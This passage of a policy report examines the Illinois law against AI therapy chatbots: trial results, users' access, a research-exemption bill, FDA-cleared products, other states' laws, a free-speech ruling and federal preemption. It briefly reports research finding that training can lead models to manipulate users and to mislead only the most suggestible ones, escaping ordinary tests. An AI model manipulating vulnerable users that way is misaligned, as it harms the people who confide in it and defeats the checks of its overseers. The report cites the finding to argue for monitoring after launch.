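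Both chatbot groups improved more than the untreated group on a standard depression questionnaire, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. These are small to medium effects by the usual conventions. Neither group improved significantly on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale, and ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

This does not prove that the two products work equally well. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect only a very large effect, and 61 percent of the ChatMind group did not finish all their sessions. Nobody in the trial was receiving psychiatric treatment, so the absence of reported safety incidents is weak evidence that the products are safe for people who are seriously ill. The conversations took place between late 2024 and early 2025, on versions of GPT-4o that are far behind the models of late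 2026. Newer models may handle a crisis better, but that needs testing, and the problem Williams and colleagues found comes from the incentives in training. They expected stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective.

Evidence from the wider literature is similarly modest. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression and mixed results for anxiety. The evidence is thinner still for Ash, the app that Illinois users are known to have lost. In slides posted by the FDA, Slingshot AI reported that 72 percent of users became less lonely in a ten-week study of 300 people, which it ran with New York University researchers. The study had no control group, so it is unknown how many would have become less lonely without the app.

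### What users lose and what they turn to

Opponents of the ban begin with the shortage of therapists. Stephan and Bay cite a figure of nearly 160 million Americans living in counties with too few therapists, and in many regions people wait more than six weeks for an appointment. The two are promoting an app, but Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association also points to the shortage, high costs and uneven access for people with insurance. Greg Beato, who co-wrote an optimistic book about AI, observed in Reason's *Maybe AI Therapists Will Suck. That Doesn't Mean We Should Ban Them* that none of the Illinois officials praising the law had mentioned how many people go untreated.

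An Ash user argued for access from experience in a piece carried by The Center Square while the bill was on the governor's desk. The writer had tried in-person therapy and support groups after a parent's death, and wanted something to talk to at two in the morning, between sessions. Someone in that position wants an app in addition to a therapist. That need would exist even in a state with plenty of therapists, so the argument for access does not rest entirely on a shortage of them.

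Hillman, who lobbied for the bill, replied that today's chatbots do not solve the therapist shortage. He told Newsday that offering a bot to someone with a real mental illness or suicidal thoughts because there are too few therapists is "such a privileged position." Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* similarly argues that the lack of accountability most affects teenagers, many in under-resourced communities, who may have no other source of help and are among the least able to recognize harm.

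But Hillman also said that "not everybody who's feeling sad needs a therapist," which counts against the Act. If people with passing troubles do not need a therapist, an app's lack of a license is a weak reason to keep it from them, yet the Act applies the same rules however severe a person's troubles are.

Developers of a therapy app cannot choose who uses it. Joe Braidwood, who founded the therapy app Yara AI with a clinical psychologist, shut it down in November 2025 for this reason. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AI could be "wonderful for everyday stress" and sleep trouble, but dangerous as soon as someone in crisis or with deep trauma reached out. This is one founder's judgment, but it carries some weight because it went against his commercial interest.

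Ash's complaint that Illinois removed the purpose-built apps and left the general-purpose chatbots is largely right about the law's effect. It is less convincing about legislators' intent, since an app marketed for therapy was an obvious target of Morgan's bill. The Ash user put the app's Illinois users at about 1,500. KQ2's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026) reports that one in six adults nationally told the health research group KFF they had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the previous year. If Illinois, with roughly ten million adults, matches the country, that is more than 1.6 million people, over a thousand times the number using Ash. Many of them may have asked only a passing question. Even so, most of the activity that worried Morgan probably happens on products his law does not clearly cover, and those products have drawn the lawsuits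 over delusions and suicides.

The complaint also assumes that purpose-built apps are safer. In Slingshot's slides, an unnamed general chatbot gives the height of Chicago's tallest building to a user who has lost a job and a partner, while Ash first asks about thoughts of self-harm. The company picked the examples, so they show a sensible design but not how often it works. The Society for Digital Mental Health contrasts developers who invest in clinical validation with general-purpose models that "face no meaningful enforcement today." Its description of those developers fits Therabot better than Ash, which has no controlled trial supporting it. The trial by Kuta and colleagues found no sign that a therapy app helps more than ChatGPT does. If the two are about equally helpful, Illinois users who switched have lost less than Slingshot suggests.

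KFF's national survey cannot show how many people switched. Finding out would require comparing Illinois with similar states before and after August 2025, including people who gave up on AI or found a therapist. Wright doubts that any law could stop people from turning to chatbots for emotional support, which she called "a very human thing to do."

Clinicians disagree less about the products now on sale than about what should happen to better ones. NASW-IL wanted the ban. Linda Michaels, a Chicago psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, told MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025) that she was "delighted" by it because a chatbot cannot question and challenge a client as a therapist does. Wright agrees that therapists must challenge as well as validate, but she sees promise in chatbots that are grounded in science, built with experts and monitored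 by humans. She told Newsday that they could help people before a crisis, although "that's not what's on the commercial market currently." She wants federal regulation.

Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist whose lab runs the Therabot research, wants larger trials and thinks the field should proceed with "much greater caution." He also objects that Illinois gives developers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective, and says the existing system is "really failing folks." His work gives him a stake in the matter, but the objection is sound. The Act as signed bans therapy chatbots even if trials show that they are safe and effective, though it probably still allows general-purpose chatbots to console people without any such evidence.

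A pathway for approving therapy apps would have to include monitoring after launch, because Williams and colleagues found that ordinary tests can miss a model that misleads only its most suggestible users. Someone would have to keep watching real conversations, as Therabot's staff did, which would be expensive and would bring back some of the human labor that makes therapy scarce. The monitoring would also let Illinois judge an app by its results, which the Act does not allow. Newsday reported in September 2025 that regulators and supporters of the state bans were open to changes.

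## Amending, copying and challenging the law

Six months after the Act took effect, Morgan proposed loosening it for researchers. He filed House Bill 5003, titled "AI-Assisted Therapy Research," on February 4, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026).

### The research exemption

The bill would lift the Act's prohibitions for AI-assisted therapy that patients receive "exclusively within a qualified research program." An academic medical center with a hospital license would have to run or supervise the program. An institutional review board, the ethics panel that oversees research on people, would have to approve it and review it at least once a year. Researchers would have to test the software for safety before any participant used it and monitor it in real time for crises and errors. Licensed professionals would have to be available to step in, and participants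 would have to consent specifically to the use of AI and the experimental nature of the treatment.

Each center would register its programs with the Department and report every year on participant numbers, serious adverse events and findings. If a center passed off a commercial service as research, it would lose the exemption for that program, face the Act's fines and have to wait at least two years to seek a new exemption. The exemption would expire on January 1, 2030, six months after the Department's deadline for advising legislators whether to keep it.

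The Illinois bill's first finding is that research could expand access to treatment "for underserved populations." But one of the bill's conditions would keep researchers from directly studying whether AI can do this, because they could use it only as an adjunct to licensed professionals' services, not as a replacement. The Therabot trial, which gave people a chatbot and compared them with people on a waiting list, would probably not qualify. A center could test whether a chatbot helps people who already have a therapist, but it would learn little about people who can't get one.

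HB 5003 also provides no way for successful products to reach the market. The Department would report on whether to continue the exemption, not on whether to relax the ban, so Jacobson's objection that developers have no way to prove an app is safe would still apply.

HB 5003 went to Morgan's Health Care Licenses Committee and then to its subcommittee on AI in health care. It returned to the Rules Committee on March 27 with no recorded vote (FastDemocracy, *HB 5003*, 2026). The House rule for this step covers bills that miss a deadline, so the return was not a rejection. In late October, Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) still listed only the 2025 Act for Illinois, which suggests that HB 5003 had not become law. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

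### Products the FDA has cleared

The day before the bill went back to the Rules Committee, ATA Action wrote to Morgan in support of it but called its logic paradoxical. It said patients could use treatment software while researchers were studying it, then lose access once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it for the market as a medical device. ATA Action counted more than 20 FDA-cleared products of this kind, called digital therapeutics, since 2017 and said that patients in Illinois were already using some.

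Supervision partly resolves the paradox, since a research participant would have clinicians watching for trouble and someone using a cleared product at home might not. But this is a reason to attach conditions to cleared products, and the Act makes no allowance for those products.

ATA Action offered two amendments and preferred the one that would exempt from the whole Act any AI tool that the FDA has approved, authorized, certified or cleared. This exemption is broad enough to free such tools even from the consent rule for recorded sessions. But it is too narrow in covering only AI tools, because the ban on unlicensed therapy also applies to software that uses no AI. The exemption therefore might not help an FDA-cleared program that uses fixed scripts.

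The second amendment would keep a clinician involved by allowing therapy that a licensed professional had "ordered or prescribed." It would also let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients if the product had FDA clearance and complied with federal health privacy law. But the Act does not count physicians as licensed professionals, so a psychiatrist's prescription would not satisfy the new rule. The amendment also keeps the bans on AI making independent therapeutic decisions and detecting emotions, and a chatbot can hardly hold a therapeutic conversation without doing one or the other.

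Neither amendment would necessarily help many chatbots. The FDA had not authorized any generative AI device for mental health by November 2025, when its outside advisers met to discuss such devices. ATA Action's count goes back to 2017, before today's chatbots existed, and the group does not claim in its letter that any of the products uses generative AI. Seeking FDA authorization has also been difficult for developers. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot with scripted replies, closed its consumer app in 2025, when about 1.5 million people used it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) attributes the closure to problems with FDA marketing authorization and competition from products such as ChatGPT.

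### What other states chose

Nevada and Utah also passed laws on AI and mental health in 2025, and Tennessee followed in 2026. Moen compares their terms on an app company's page.

| Law | In force | Main rule for companies | Maximum fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | May 7, 2025 | Mental health chatbots are legal but must disclose that they are AI and protect users' data | $2,500 |
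| Nevada AB 406 | July 1, 2025 | No AI that claims to be a therapist or is built to do a therapist's work | $15,000 |
| Illinois HB 1806 | August 1, 2025 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | July 1, 2026 | No advertising of AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |

Utah addressed Morgan's first complaint, that chatbots deceive users, but rejected the ban he based on his second, that software is unfit to provide therapy. A chatbot there must disclose that it is not human before the first use, after a user has been away for seven days and whenever a user asks. Its maker may not sell users' health information or use what they type to target advertisements at them. A company that files a safety policy with the state gains an affirmative defense, so it can escape liability by proving that it met the law's conditions. Illinois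 offers developers no comparable defense. Its confidentiality rule applies to licensed professionals, so it does little for someone who confides in a chatbot with no therapist involved.

Nevada bans companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a human provided it, and from implying that a system is a therapist or a doctor. It also restricts clinicians' use of AI in direct care and bars schools from using it as a counselor. The words "specifically programmed" make it fairly clear that the ban doesn't cover an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT, which is open to dispute under the Illinois Act. Both laws have the same disadvantage, which is that people can still take their troubles to a product that wasn't designed to help with them.

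Utah's law is the better model if legislators are mainly worried about deception, because it addresses that problem while keeping chatbots available. Illinois's law makes more sense if they believe no current chatbot is safe enough to treat people, but then they need a way to tell when one becomes safe enough.

### In what sense Illinois was first

The Utah and Nevada laws were both in force before Pritzker signed the Act, so Travis Gilly's abstract on Legal Theory Blog is wrong to call Illinois the "first state to regulate artificial intelligence in therapy." The narrower claim that Illinois was the first to ban AI therapy is also doubtful, because Nevada had already outlawed products built to provide it.

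Illinois was the first to tie the ban to licensing, by reserving therapy for licensed people and treating an AI therapist as an unlicensed provider. Other legislators copied this feature. The American Psychological Association had urged something similar in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission in late 2024, arguing that the prohibitions in licensing laws should apply to chatbots as they do to unqualified people.

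### Counting the states that followed

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026), an article for Becker's Hospital Review, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The total depends on what counts as a ban. Tennessee's law covers advertising and other representations, so a company there can apparently offer a therapy chatbot without presenting it as a qualified professional.

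Moen confirms four bans, in Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont. He omits Colorado and Maine, but he included only laws whose official text he had read. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026), a guide for therapists, names both among the states that acted in 2026. At least four states therefore have bans, or six if the Colorado and Maine laws are also bans, as Ruder's headline implies.

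Rhode Island's law, in force since June 22, 2026, is the clearest copy of the Illinois Act. Moen finds that it follows the Act's structure "almost word for word." Vermont passed its own version of the licensing rule in June 2026.

A larger group of states has regulated companion chatbots, which carry on a continuing, often emotional relationship with a user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve such states, not including Illinois. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI, protect minors and respond to a crisis. They may do more than the Act about the conversations that worried Morgan, because they cover some products not sold as therapy. Their definitions differ, though, and most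 do not cover every general-purpose chatbot.

### California's veto

California, the most populous state, came close to adopting a version of the Illinois law. Senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 903 in January 2026. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), an early version would have barred anyone except licensed professionals from providing or advertising therapy, including through internet-based AI. Its wording nearly matched that of the Illinois Act.

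The bill then moved away from its model in ways that addressed several of the Act's weak points. By July, its definition of psychotherapy covered diagnosis and treatment but not services that merely "improve" mental health. It exempted research and any tool that the FDA had reviewed and allowed, provided clinicians used the tool as the agency intended. The final version appears to have let AI detect emotions if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result, whereas Illinois bans AI emotion detection outright. It also replaced the general ban on unlicensed therapy with a ban on companies advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots.

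Padilla's bill, unlike Morgan's, drew open opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the California Medical Association, the state's hospital association, its chamber of commerce and the technology trade group TechNet among the opponents. TechNet objected that the bill would reduce access to care (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). Padilla's office acknowledged in its announcement, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

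The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate gave final approval 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, as LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records. Both majorities far exceeded the two-thirds needed for an override, but the legislative session had ended a month earlier.

Newsom was willing to regulate AI in other ways. In the same month as the veto, he signed a bill that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets injured children sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). California already prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving their advice. The state restricts false claims and some risky products but does not bar AI from therapeutic conversations.

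### The free-speech challenge

Any law against a chatbot can be challenged as a restriction on speech. The Supreme Court made such challenges harder for states to defeat on March 31, 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who used only conversation in her work, challenged a Colorado law that barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed them to support a minor's gender transition.

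Two lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and asked only whether it was rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The Supreme Court held, 8 to 1, that they should have applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and sent the case back. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not lose its protection "simply because it can be described as therapy," as quoted in *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)*, an entry in MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia.

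Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) describes the two ways Colorado might have defended its law as a rule about conduct. The state could have argued that the restricted speech was closely tied to a separate unlawful act, such as a traditional crime, or that the law restricted the speech for reasons unrelated to its content. The Court found that neither applied.

A chatbot company could likewise argue that neither applies in Illinois, because a therapy chatbot only exchanges words and there is no separate act to punish. Whether the Act covers a conversation also depends on the conversation's purpose. A program may discuss recipes with a lonely user, but the state may fine its maker if the service exists to treat the user's depression. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, reads the ruling broadly. It argues in *SCOTUS to Colorado* that labeling a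 restriction a rule about business conduct does not allow states to bar AI systems from making certain recommendations.

Illinois has a good answer. Chiles had a license and objected to a limit on which views she could express, but the Act limits who may conduct therapy, without favoring any view they express to clients. A chatbot may not treat a client, whether it affirms or challenges the client's beliefs. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that the case would have been closer if Colorado's law had been "content-based but viewpoint-neutral." The Act seems to be at most content-based, not viewpoint-based. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have upheld even Colorado's law as a regulation of medical practice.

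Kagan's concurrence leaves the question open. She called such a case closer without saying the state would win it, and only two justices signed the opinion. The Court also did not have to decide whether a program's output is its maker's speech, or what rights users have to hear it.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, Illinois would have trouble defending the Act. Protecting people in crisis is surely a compelling interest, but the ban covers mild stress as well as serious illness, and it would apply even to a chatbot that trials had proved safe. It also probably doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. A challenger could cite Utah to show that a state can require disclosure and safety measures without a ban.

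*Chiles* will most likely weaken parts of the Act without invalidating all of it. Illinois can most easily defend penalties for a chatbot's false claim to hold a license, since fraud has never had full First Amendment protection. It would have much more difficulty defending the word "improve," which could require a license for ordinary encouragement. The rules on how therapists use AI look safer, because most of them govern a professional's choice of tools.

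### Federal preemption

Congress could override the Act regardless of how the courts rule on free speech. On May 22, 2025, the same day the Illinois Senate passed HB 1806, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, a month before Pritzker signed the Act.

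In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for a legislative proposal to Congress that would override them with a national standard. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The order criticizes Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but does not name the Illinois Act. It says the proposal should leave state child-safety laws in place but makes no similar exception for health licensing. The child-safety exception would do little for Illinois, because the Act protects clients of every age and has no separate rules for minors.

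The Act's design may protect it better than any exception in the order. The ban on unlicensed therapy applies to both people and software, with or without AI, so Illinois could defend it as ordinary professional licensing. The limits on what therapists may delegate to AI would be much easier to challenge because they apply only to AI. The strength of this argument would depend on the wording Congress chose.

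In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) listed Illinois among the states that were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. In July, Pritzker signed a law on AI risks that resembled bills in California and New York. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling," Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. But at the end of September, according to WilmerHale, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that prefers industry self-regulation to government oversight.

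Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Pritzker promptly asked them for a national framework covering privacy, AI safety and data centers, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming* (2026). A moratorium like the one of 2025 now looks unlikely, but a federal framework could either set a minimum that states may exceed or replace their laws with a single standard. Trump would have to sign it unless two-thirds of each house overrode his veto, so preemption could return as a condition of his signature.
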